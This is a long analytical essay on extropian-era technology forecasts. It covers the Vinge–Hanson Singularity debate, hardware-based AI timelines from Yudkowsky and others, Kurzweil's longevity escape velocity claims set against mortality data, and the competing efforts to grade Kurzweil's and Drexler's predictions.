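Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine a single idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people, including Good, Drexler and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the extropian list.

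Vinge had suggested that people were beginning to build devices that could run simulations faster than brains can, and that the resulting speedup might look almost vertical to humans. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and he raised two objections. First, progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, even though the processors involved, human brains, ran at the same speed throughout. Second, computers had become vastly faster in the century since without much increase in the rate of progress, at least by economists' usual measures.

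Hal Finney replied that many things affect progress, so powerful computers might still make a difference. He added that the world's computers might so far have been too weak for the effect to show. He suggested comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. If the trends continued, computers would make up most of the combined power within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might grow thousands and then millions of times over.

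This was a better argument than one about the speed of a single processor, because it allowed for the size of the workforce. But the condition about problem-solving methods means that the argument still depends on software. Hanson also pointed out that even if total computing power was the right measure and kept growing at its present rate, the result might be a doubling every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

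Finney thought that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which the world could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth. More inventions therefore do little to speed up an economy that is already slow to adopt the ones it has. The delay Hanson describes is similar to the fixed delay in the table, except that it comes after the invention.

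Finney also mentioned Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion the year before, but he didn't use it to predict a date for superhuman AI. He used it as an example of a machine that could explore billions of positions, and so model one small part of the world on a scale no person could match.

Another list member, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI, nanotechnology or quantum computers made discoveries come at an astronomical rate. He said only one of them had to work. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much. He complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

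In his reply, Vinge, the best-known forecaster of the Singularity, reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He then ranked some possible futures by likelihood, though he called it "really foolish" to bet on them. The first was a very sudden takeoff from huge numbers of small computers working together. The second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

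Hanson gave up at this point. He had assumed Vinge had a specific theory to defend, but now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would then change, but Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them. Hanson compared him to Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private views on when it would arrive.

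### Blue Gene and the two-gigahertz chip

On 6 December 1999 John Clark told the list that IBM would spend $100 million over five years on Blue Gene, a supercomputer with more than a million processors for studying how proteins fold. List members spent the day working out what this meant for AI. Dan Hook had read that the machine would manage 10¹⁵ operations a second, which he compared with 10¹⁷ for the brain, a figure he attributed to "various people". He thought the hardware was coming along but the software was weak. He also thought protein folding was disturbingly close to designing nanomachines, so he became more pessimistic about getting AI before military nanotechnology.

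Robert Bradbury was delighted by the same news. He replied that, by Moravec's numbers, a brain needed only about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a tenth of what Blue Gene would provide. He got a lower figure, 10¹¹ to 10¹², by counting only how often the cells of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) fire, which left out the thousands of connections through which each cell passes on its signals. Nobody could get a useful date from Blue Gene without settling which figure was right, because the highest and lowest in this exchange differ by a factor of a million, or forty years of progress if speeds double every two years.

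In another message Bradbury forecast "brains on a desk" between 2007 and 2015. He calculated that Blue Gene's chips would cost about $16 million at the price of ordinary processors, or about $819,000 at the price of memory chips. If the cost fell to $8,000, he expected many companies to work very hard at replacing "wet brains with dry brains". He also calculated that the machine would draw more current than his house could supply. He gave the software much less thought, because he believed that programs imitating networks of nerve cells already existed and that only computer design had held them back.

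Eugene Leitl doubted that IBM had anything so advanced in mind. Each processor would have little memory, which limited what programmers could do with it. Yudkowsky hoped to rent Blue Gene or something like it, and announced, in a line that Bradbury quoted, "Both versions of the apocalypse remain on schedule." He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and improve itself by rewriting its own code. Later that day he wrote that any half-decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to IBM's hardware, but he worried that his side might need such hardware to develop the seed.

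Newspapers made the same comparison. In November 2002, the press story *US to create 'computer brain'* reported that IBM would build two supercomputers for the US Department of Energy. They would make 500 trillion calculations a second, which the story gave as roughly the "thinking capacity" of a human brain. The story also said that the gap between man and machine was narrowing, which was true at least of calculations per second.

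The most direct use of a new chip as evidence came in August 2001, in *The Dazzle Effect* (Hixson, 2001). Charles Hixson had reread Yudkowsky's essay the day before and done "a bit of arithmetic". He assumed that computer speeds were doubling every 18 months as of March 2001 and that each doubling would take half as long as the last. The doublings would then take three years in total, so the curve would go vertical in March 2004. As support, he listed recent news: a two-gigahertz chip from a company he had never heard of, circuit boards that held eight processors, and a faster kind of cable. He recalled an estimate that a seed AI would need at least 32 two-gigahertz processors, and calculated that about $10,000 would buy twice that many by the end of the year.

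Hixson applied Yudkowsky's calculation too early. In that calculation, the intervals begin to halve only once human-equivalent AIs are designing the computers. In March 2001 people were still designing them, so there was no reason for the next doubling to take nine months. The chips and cables were real, but they fit the existing 18-month trend, so they were no evidence that doubling was about to speed up. Hixson did add that software, "as always", was the sticky point.

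### Clemmensen and the year 2006

Dan Clemmensen, who designed data communications systems, told the list in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001) that he stood by his 1996 prediction that the singularity would come no later than 2006. He also recalled telling another member to disregard any prediction that looked more than a year ahead. He joked that only the inertia of the cable and telephone companies could delay the singularity. His own cable connection had arrived four years after the company promised it. The joke contains a fair objection to his forecast, since faster processors had not helped to get the cable laid.

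The date came up again in January 2002, when someone on the list referred to the singularity "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky said Clemmensen was the only person he knew who had predicted that date. Clemmensen agreed that people should be very careful with it, calling it "arbitrary" because in 1996 he had simply said the singularity would happen within ten years. He said it was a guess, though "not completely ridiculous", and gave his reasons.

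One possibility was that the singularity might be the end of an exponential curve, in which case, he wrote, most people would not see it in the data until it had nearly arrived. In a 1998 message Clemmensen had claimed that the curve was already easier to see than in 1898, when people could be excused for missing it. The other possibility was a "phase change", a sudden shift like water freezing. He thought that people had built a "substrate" of computing power rich enough that a single breakthrough might be all that was missing. As the substrate improved, a smaller breakthrough would be enough, until one person or a small group could create a superintelligence without warning.

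The second idea could be right, but it gives no reason to prefer 2006 to 2016 or 2036, because nobody knew how big a breakthrough was needed or how its size depended on computing power. Both ideas also explain in advance why there would be no visible sign of the singularity in 2002, so someone who accepts them can keep expecting it until the end of 2006, whatever happens before then.

Clemmensen also believed that everyone who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, so that the forecasts were converging on his own. He had some grounds for this at the time, because Yudkowsky's dates had moved earlier. However, the long-running web page *Futurist Thought and Singularity* describes people becoming more cautious over time and moving their dates later. Its writer had made a "gut-feeling estimate" in about 1998 that the necessary technology would exist by some point between late 2010 and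 late 2014. Members of one email list also read each other's messages, so a shared shift in their predictions is weak evidence that the shift is right.

### The Singularity Institute's timetable

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another list member, wrote that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had gone from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected time. He explained the change:

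- He had stopped imagining a distant day when the whole human race would pool its computers, because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary PCs.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude (a thousand to ten thousand times). Brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain needed huge numbers of them to do jobs that a fast chip could do one step at a time.
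- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he had expected. So, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He used to ask how ridiculous it was to think he would ever draw a pension. Now he asked how soon he had to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

He did not mention that, given the second reason, he could no longer use the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold cut brings the match between computer and brain forward by twenty years, and a ten-thousandfold cut by 27. This moves the date in the 1996 calculation from 2021 to 2001 or earlier. The hardware was therefore already good enough, or nearly so, and his date now depended on how long the software would take. For that he relied on his confidence in his own design. The last reason concerns his planning and is not evidence that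 AI would arrive sooner. Someone planning his life around an event needs to know how early it might come, which is naturally earlier than the date by which he is sure it will have happened.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky treated 2010 only as the deadline by which he needed an AI, and said explicitly that it was not the most likely date. A year or so later, in 2001, he also expected an AI at about that time. Garfinkel's essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes Yudkowsky and his small team at the Singularity Institute as expecting their "final stage AI" to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

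He had also changed his view of how much work it would take. In the *Plan* he argued that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He therefore wanted volunteers around the world to write its core as open-source software, and hoped that an industry would grow up around their work. After the Institute opened in July 2000, he wrote in an added note that a private research team might manage it in three stages, thanks to a better understanding of seed AI. He kept the older plan as a fallback.

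Flare, a new programming language, was one of the first steps in the *Plan*. AI would begin as a tool that helped programmers find their mistakes, and would later improve the programs that translate code for computers to run, including its own. The Institute took the language on. *Earth Needs Flare* (2001), the foreword to the language's documentation, said that Flare contained ideas that had "never been seen before" and that its developers expected to use it to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in another language.

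Flare was at least an attempt to deal with the software that hardware forecasts left out. But a better programming language only helps people write down a design for a mind once they have one. Garfinkel, who had not evaluated the work in detail, thought the claims for Flare were overconfident and the Institute's technical writing from those years had been of little clear use to later AI. Nobody had built the final stage AI by 2010 or by 2020.

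### Does the early record count against Yudkowsky?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI policy (not the journalist who debated Drexler), published his essay in 2022. By then Yudkowsky believed that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought the risk was serious but much lower, and he wanted people to give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time. His two "fairly clearcut" examples of failure were the Institute's dates and the nanotechnology forecast for 2010. He argued that they showed Yudkowsky had been wrong before about short timelines, had been very confident about the route to AI, and perhaps tended to overrate his own insights.

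One of Garfinkel's more disputable examples concerns hardware. Yudkowsky had once derived a date for superhuman AI from hardware alone, but in a 2008 debate with Hanson he expected a small team to build a self-improving AI in a basement with little computing power. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and Garfinkel judged that later events had favored Hanson on this point. In fairness to Yudkowsky, Garfinkel noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a long-running attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

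Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He considered it normally unfair to select someone's bad forecasts, even when the critic admits it. He made an exception because many people already deferred to Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes. Yudkowsky had not had time to check the essay, and Garfinkel thought there was about a 50% chance he would need to correct something. Because the examples were selected, readers can use them as evidence that Yudkowsky made serious mistakes but not to estimate how often he was wrong.

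Yudkowsky's defenders usually say that he was very young and has since disowned the work. He was 17 when he announced the essay with the 2021 calculation, and 21 for most of 2001. Chalmers notes that the essay is now labelled "obsolete", and that in later work Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware. Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to bring up such old work, but he did not think twenty was all that young. He also found that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes was mostly about his failure to see how hard it would be to make an AI safe, rather than his failed dates.

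The defence works well for the 2021 calculation, which Yudkowsky put on the web as a teenager and later withdrew. It is weaker for the Institute's plans, because he founded the Institute to carry them out, and some of his confidence outlasted the texts he disowned. In an essay that Garfinkel dates to 2005 or earlier, Yudkowsky still thought that his theory of AI might let the project succeed with only a few brilliant people, though the quoted passage gives no date for success.

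Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Garfinkel's whole approach. He argued that people who make big claims in a new field will get some of them wrong, and that those with cleaner records have mostly made no such claims. He accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving reliable probabilities. Chalmers had already treated the 1996 essay similarly, analysing the speed explosion carefully but rejecting the date.

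## How did cloning and genetics lead to forecasts of unlimited lifespans?

Between 1996 and 2000, biologists cloned a sheep from an adult cell, grew human embryonic stem cells and drafted the human genome. Some life-extension enthusiasts concluded that doctors would reverse the diseases of old age within the lifetimes of people already alive. In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespan every year. If that continued, people could live indefinitely. US life expectancy has risen by about two years in total since 2001.

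### What biologists could do by 2000

Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg and fused the egg with an udder cell from another sheep. They needed 277 attempts to get one lamb. Dolly showed that an egg could reset an adult cell's genes to produce a whole animal, which many biologists had thought impossible in mammals. The obvious use was in breeding farm animals with altered genes. Cloning did not extend the life of the sheep that supplied the cell, because a clone is a separate animal, like a twin born later.

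Embryonic stem cells were closer to medical use. In November 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin reported growing them from human embryos left over from fertility treatment. These cells can keep dividing and can turn into any tissue in the body, so doctors might one day use them to replace damaged cells. Biologists also hoped to combine cloning and stem cells in "therapeutic cloning". They would put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg, let it grow into an early embryo and take stem cells that the patient's immune system would accept. In 2000 this was only a plan, and nobody obtained human stem cells this way until 2013.

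The draft genome, announced in June 2000, listed most of the three billion chemical letters in human DNA. It helped researchers find genes much faster, but they still had to work out what most of the genes did and then develop treatments.

Alcor is an American organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. In 1999 its magazine *Cryonics* carried an advertisement for a conference on life extension. The advertisement began with the cloning of mammals, which most people had recently considered science fiction. It then claimed that cloning and embryonic stem cells "promise to make it possible to reverse all the major degenerative diseases" within readers' lifetimes, and that even ageing was under heavy attack.

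To treat even one such disease, doctors would have to grow the right type of cell, get it to the right place, make it work with the surviving tissue and prevent it from forming tumours. The advertisement mentioned none of these steps. But it is weak evidence of what Alcor's members expected by any particular year, because it was meant to sell tickets at $200 to $400 and a young reader's lifetime could run to 2060 or later.

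Cryonicists had also expected rejuvenation before anyone cloned a sheep. Fight Aging!'s *Overestimating the Near Future*, a 2011 blog post, quotes an article that the cryonics researcher Mike Darwin co-wrote in 1987. The article predicted drugs to rejuvenate the brain by the early years of the twenty-first century, and significant rejuvenation of skin, bone and the immune system by the century's early decades. The later milestones may have made these existing hopes more credible.

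### Adding a year every year

Kurzweil made his forecast at the end of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, under the heading "Plan to Stick Around". Kurzweil, then in his early fifties, told his readers that most of them would probably live to see the Singularity, because human lifespan was another exponential trend. His argument had four steps:

1. In the eighteenth century, people added a few days to human longevity every year.
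2. In the nineteenth century, they added a couple of weeks every year.
3. By 2001 they were adding almost half a year every year.
4. With genomics, better drug design, therapeutic cloning and related work, they would be adding "more than a year every year within ten years".

The last step matters because of a simple sum. Suppose you can expect to live another 30 years. After one year you would normally have about 29 left. If medicine has meanwhile added half a year for people of your age, you have 29.5. If it has added a whole year, you have 30 again, and if it has added more than that, your expected death is further away than when you started:

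remaining years next year = remaining years now − 1 + years gained

Enthusiasts now call this threshold "longevity escape velocity". Reaching it would make life open-ended only if the gains continued, because remaining life expectancy would start to fall again as soon as they stopped. It also would not prevent fatal accidents. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives a death rate of 124.5 per 100,000 for Americans aged 25 to 34. Someone who faced that risk every year, without ever ageing, would live for another 800 years on average.

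The calculation works only if the added years go to people who are already adults. Kurzweil has since explained that he meant remaining life expectancy, but historical figures like his usually describe life expectancy at birth. That rises when fewer babies die, which does not give a 60-year-old any more time.

Kurzweil's own historical figures also suggest a later date. The annual gain in life expectancy rose from a couple of weeks to almost half a year. That is about a thirteenfold increase, or fewer than four doublings in at least a century. At that pace, the next doubling would take more than 25 years. His forecast required the new biology to shorten this to ten, but he did not estimate how much any of the new techniques would extend life.

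The figure of almost half a year was also too high. Life expectancy at birth was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and about 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up. If Kurzweil had started from 0.2 and kept his ten-year doubling, he would have put the threshold at about 2024.

The longest record of life expectancy shows linear growth, not exponential growth. *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, by Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, reports that life expectancy in the countries doing best each year has risen by almost 2.5 years per decade since about 1840.

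| Measure | Years gained per calendar year |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figure for 2001 | Almost 0.5 |
| Kurzweil's forecast for 2011 | More than 1 |
| World, around 2001 | About 0.3 |
| Best-performing countries since about 1840 | Almost 0.25 |
| United States, around 2001 | About 0.2 |
| United States, 2001 to 2024 | Less than 0.1 |

Americans' life expectancy at birth was about 77 years in 2001 and 79.0 in 2024. If the yearly gain had climbed from half a year to a full year by 2011 and then stayed there, life expectancy would have been about 97 in 2024. The official figure for 2025 isn't available yet, but McPhillips (2026), in *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*, reports that the death rate fell to the lowest level ever recorded, so life expectancy probably rose again. Experts told her that a sharp fall in drug overdoses probably played a large part.

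A single year's gain can also be misleading. US life expectancy rose by 1.1 years in 2022, which is above Kurzweil's threshold, but it rose because fewer people were dying of Covid-19, and the gain only partly reversed a fall of more than two years since 2019.

Death rates among older people are a better test. In the figures from Xu and colleagues, Americans aged 75 to 84 die at 2.4 times the rate of those aged 65 to 74, so the risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age. To offset this increase, the death rate at every age would have to fall by a little over 8% every year. In 2024 it fell by about 2% in both groups, roughly a quarter of the necessary decline, and that was a good year because Covid deaths were still falling.

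### Average lifespan and the longest life

Life expectancy is the average age at death, and maximum lifespan is the greatest age that anyone reaches. If half of all babies died at birth and everyone else died at 80, life expectancy would be 40. Saving all the babies would double it to 80, but no one would live past 80, and preventing deaths at birth could not raise life expectancy any further.

Much of the historical gain was of this kind. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) observes that life expectancy at birth has risen sharply while life expectancy at the age of 100 has hardly changed. The US figures for 2024 show a milder version of this pattern, with life expectancy rising by 0.6 years at birth but only 0.2 years at age 65.

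*In Search of Limits*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, discusses the popular beliefs that life expectancy cannot exceed about 85 years and that nobody can live much beyond 120. The first can be false even if the second is true. Life expectancy for women in Japan passed 85 in the early 2000s and is now about 87, but the oldest person on record is still Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at the age of 122. Kurzweil's forecast also required the maximum lifespan to rise quickly, because people who gained more than a year of life expectancy every year would eventually pass any fixed limit.

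Statisticians calculate the official averages from the death rates of a single year, so the averages don't account for future medicine. In *United States Life Tables, 2024*, Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) describe an alternative called a cohort table, which follows people born in the same year until all of them have died. Today's children could live well beyond 79 on average, but nobody can complete their cohort table while any of them are alive.

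### The forecast that Hanson posted

The extropian list had seen a much more modest forecast three years before Kurzweil's essay. In April, *The Future of Longevity* (Hanson, 1998) quoted at length from an article in *Science* by the demographer John Wilmoth, which Hanson called "thoughtful". Wilmoth argued that the most reliable way to forecast life expectancy was to extend the long-term trend in death rates. He cited an independent study that had done this and forecast 84.3 years for the United States in 2050. The US figure in 1998 was 76.7, so the forecast implied a gain of about 0.15 years per year.

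Wilmoth also considered a recent advance in which researchers used a gene to stop the shortening of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, in human cells dividing in a dish. The popular media responded with what he called "rather extraordinary claims" about surviving to unprecedented ages. He did not dismiss such hopes, but he compared the advance with two earlier ones. Robert Koch's isolation of the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 helped bring about a wave of public health measures around 1900, and Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin's effects in 1928 led to antibiotic treatment in the 1940s.

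Discoveries of that size helped produce the old trend, so anyone who extends it already assumes that more of them will come. A forecaster who adds years for cloning or telomeres is counting them twice, unless there is reason to expect more from them than from germ theory and antibiotics. This seems to me the most useful point anyone made in the debate, and it also applies to milestones in other fields.

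Critics complained that demographers extended trends without considering what caused them. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The future of human longevity*, Wilmoth thought this complaint was valid only if people understood the causes well enough to build them into a better forecast.

Extrapolation can still go badly wrong if the forecaster picks an unusual period. In February 2001 S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues published a projection in *Science*, and Haycock described it for the news service BioWorld. They extended the trends of 1985 to 1995 and found that US life expectancy would not reach 85 until 2182, or 100 until the twenty-sixth century. The study that Wilmoth cited had projected almost 85 by 2050, 132 years sooner. Wilmoth had warned that it was "imprudent, if not foolhardy" to project 50 to 100 years ahead from less than 20 years of experience, and Olshansky's team had used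 ten.

The forecast of 84.3 has also been somewhat optimistic so far. A straight line from 1998 to 2050 would have put US life expectancy at 80.5 in 2024, the halfway point, but the actual figure was 1.5 years lower. To reach 84.3 by 2050, life expectancy would now have to rise by about 0.2 years annually.

### Could repair break the trend?

The enthusiasts' best reply is that past gains in lifespan cannot show how fast lifespans would grow if doctors learned to repair the damage that builds up in the body with age. Those gains came mostly from preventing infections, saving infants and treating particular diseases. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea of escape velocity in the 2000s, added that the first repairs would not have to be perfect. If they gave a 60-year-old another 20 healthy years, researchers would have those 20 years to develop something better.

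This is a reasonable argument that the trend could break, but it contains no date. In 2002 Life Extension Magazine's publisher held that nobody could calculate the effect of future medical advances on longevity. If so, nobody could calculate that the annual gain in longevity would pass one year by 2011.

Trials have since shown that doctors can repair some tissues. In 2025 the company Vertex reported on twelve people with severe type 1 diabetes who had received a full dose of insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. A year after treatment, ten of them no longer needed insulin. People hoped for this kind of treatment in 1998. However, it repairs the damage of only one disease, and patients have to take drugs to stop their bodies rejecting the cells.

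Attempts to treat ageing itself have gone less well. Old tissue contains "senescent" cells, which have stopped dividing and can harm the cells around them. Mice live longer when researchers remove these senescent cells. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology tested a drug meant to clear them from arthritic knees, and it relieved pain no better than a placebo. No trial has shown that repairing the damage of ageing makes people live longer. A direct test would take decades, so the lack of one doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support an early date either.

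Fight Aging! blames regulation for much of the delay, arguing that laboratories had demonstrated many of the 1987 predictions to some degree by 2000. Darwin replied that checking his old forecasts had been "a profoundly depressing experience". He said his team had revived dogs without brain damage after more than 16 minutes of cardiac arrest, yet years later doctors still had no drug for that kind of injury in people. Regulators can delay a treatment that works, but they are not to blame when a drug does no better than a placebo, and forecasters in 1987 already knew that new medicines had to pass trials.

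### From 2011 to 2032

Kurzweil has kept the same threshold but postponed its date, from 2011 in his 2001 forecast to 2029 by 2016. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a lecture in which he said "roughly 2032", and Business Today (2026) still gives that year. In the 15 years between 2001 and 2016, the date moved 18 years later. It has moved only three years since then, so the wait has shrunk from 13 years to about six.

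Kurzweil's reasons have also changed. In 2001 he relied on genomics and therapeutic cloning, but he now expects most from AI, including simulated trials that would replace tests on people. That could remove one of the delays Darwin complained about, if regulators came to trust the simulations. Kurzweil will turn 84 in 2032, and critics link such dates to the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just before they expect to die.

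He has also become more careful about what the threshold would mean. "I don't guarantee immortality," he said in an interview carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2025). In the MIT lecture he said that the gains would start with people most diligent about their health. Even if he were right, national life expectancy might barely change at first, so critics would need death rates for that group to check his claim in 2032.

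## How accurate were the forecasts that have come due?

All the forecasts of a complete transformation that have come due have failed. Smaller forecasts about computers and software did much better, though it is hard to say by how much. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, volunteers who checked his forecasts for 2009 found about 42%, and one critic found 7%. The graders used different lists, interpreted the same sentences differently, and disagreed about how late a forecast could come true and still count as correct.

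Some members of the extropian mailing list wanted to check its past predictions. In March 2001, in a thread called *Re: Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?*, Randy Smith wrote that he would love to see all the list's failed predictions in one place and was sure there were "plenty of targets". He had tried to collect them himself but had given up because the archive's search tool was too slow.

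### Seven forecasters in 1995

In 1995 *Extropy* published "Future Forecasts", in which seven people gave dates for major advances. Reboil lists them as Drexler, More, Szabo, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge, the computer scientist Mark Miller, and the futurist FM-2030. FM-2030, who died in 2000, had taken that name because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030.

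Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, graded their answers in "Grading Extropian Predictions". His *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) mentions two of the subjects, neither of which exists: indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", presumably machines that would mine asteroids to make copies of themselves.

Drexler came last of the seven, according to a reader's comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comment lists four things he expected by 2026:

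| Drexler's forecast for 2026 | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|
| Complete molecular assemblers | A microscope tip that placed 18 carbon atoms on silicon, in a preprint |
| Revival of people frozen after death | Rat kidneys that worked after researchers froze, rewarmed and transplanted them |
| Uploaded minds | A wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain |
| A substantial part of the economy outside the solar system | None |

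The commenter may have garbled the last item. The nearest star is more than four light years away, and the asteroids Tabarrok mentions are inside the solar system. Even if Drexler meant only an economy beyond Earth, the forecast has failed, because nearly all economic activity in space still consists of satellites that serve people on the ground.

These failures are closely connected. Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that molecular machines would repair frozen patients cell by cell, and cheap self-copying machines would make it much easier to build an industry in space. The other forecasts had little chance once the assemblers failed to appear, so the four failures are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

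His later dates were also easier to refute. In 1986 he had allowed ten to fifty years for assemblers, a range that doesn't end until 2036. When asked in 1995 for a date, he apparently gave one, and it turned out to be too early.

Ranking the seven against one another also favours whoever gave the latest date for an advance that nobody has yet made, whether that date came from good judgement or general pessimism. If someone had built an assembler in 2020, Drexler might have come first on that question. The ranking does show that the seven disagreed, since identical dates would have produced a tie.

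### Four attempts to grade Kurzweil

People have checked Kurzweil's record more thoroughly than anyone else's, because his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in many short statements.

Kurzweil was among the first to grade these forecasts. According to Wikipedia (2018), he rated 89 of his 108 forecasts for 2009 as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would probably come true within a few years. He rated another three as partially correct, two as about ten years off, and one, which he had meant as a joke, as wrong. In a later and longer review, he counted 115 of 147 forecasts as correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a combined 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, called this accuracy rate "stunning".

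Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, independently checked Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He first drew ten at random and graded them himself. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one he could not classify. He then divided Kurzweil's text into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who graded them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172.

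Of the grades the volunteers gave, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Volunteers who graded more statements counted for more, but the result barely changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for charitable work, judged 30% of the statements true and 57% false.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The volunteers who graded the predictions came mainly through LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started, where many readers took superhuman AI seriously. General hostility to the subject is therefore unlikely to explain their grades, though they may have had other biases.

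The programmer Dan Luu got a much lower figure in 2022. Diamandis's article had linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded the version of the list from the time of the article and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

| Grader | Forecasts | Correct, by the grader's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
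| Armstrong alone | 10 at random, for 2009 | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains only a small part of the difference. Without the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts, his score would fall from 86% to 78%. If the nine volunteers had counted all the undecided cases as correct, he would still have reached only 54%. Most of the gap must come from how the graders read the forecasts and what they believed about the world in 2009.

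Armstrong repeated the exercise when the book's forecasts for 2019 came due. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports considerably worse results than for 2009, with assessors finding more than half of the forecasts strongly wrong. Armstrong noted that the extra ten years could have helped Kurzweil, by giving long trends time to outweigh short-term accidents, or hurt him, by giving more things time to go wrong.

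Predictions for later years were also less accurate in a more recent set of forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions in it for 2022 to 2024 and graded 19 as totally correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous and seven as wrong. The totally correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. One person did the grading, and Kokotajlo had offered the story only as one way things might go, but the result is still impressive for such a fast-changing field.

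### How one forecast can be both right and wrong

Kurzweil wrote of 2009 that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and that "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional". A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first statement false and the second true. That is 50% accuracy if the statements are scored separately, but zero if they are scored as a single forecast that long-distance roads would become intelligent while local roads stayed conventional. The second was also very easy to get right, because it would have been true even if nobody had ever thought of an intelligent road.

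Someone who likes Kurzweil can raise his score by splitting a sentence into two forecasts when one half was likely to come true anyway. Splitting can also lower his score. If three other forecasts depend on one that failed, a critic can count four failures where Kurzweil might count one.

Kurzweil also often doesn't say how common a technology will be. "X is in use" could mean that one laboratory has it or that most people do. Commenters suspected that Kurzweil counted a forecast as correct if the product was on sale somewhere, whereas many graders looked for it in ordinary life. One commenter pointed out that misunderstandings would usually count against Kurzweil, because a grader who misreads a forecast is testing a different claim about the future, and most such claims are false.

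Even a numerical forecast may depend on a definition. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post that quotes the book, includes his forecast that a $1,000 computer would roughly equal the computing ability of the human brain. In 2019 a graphics card at about that price could do around 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second. Kurzweil had estimated the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶, so the card was more than a thousand times too slow by his own standard. It was only about ten times too slow by Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, and more than fast enough by the lowest figures that Bradbury gave the extropian list in 1999. Kurzweil should be held to the estimate he published, but graders who see only the quoted forecast can choose a different one.

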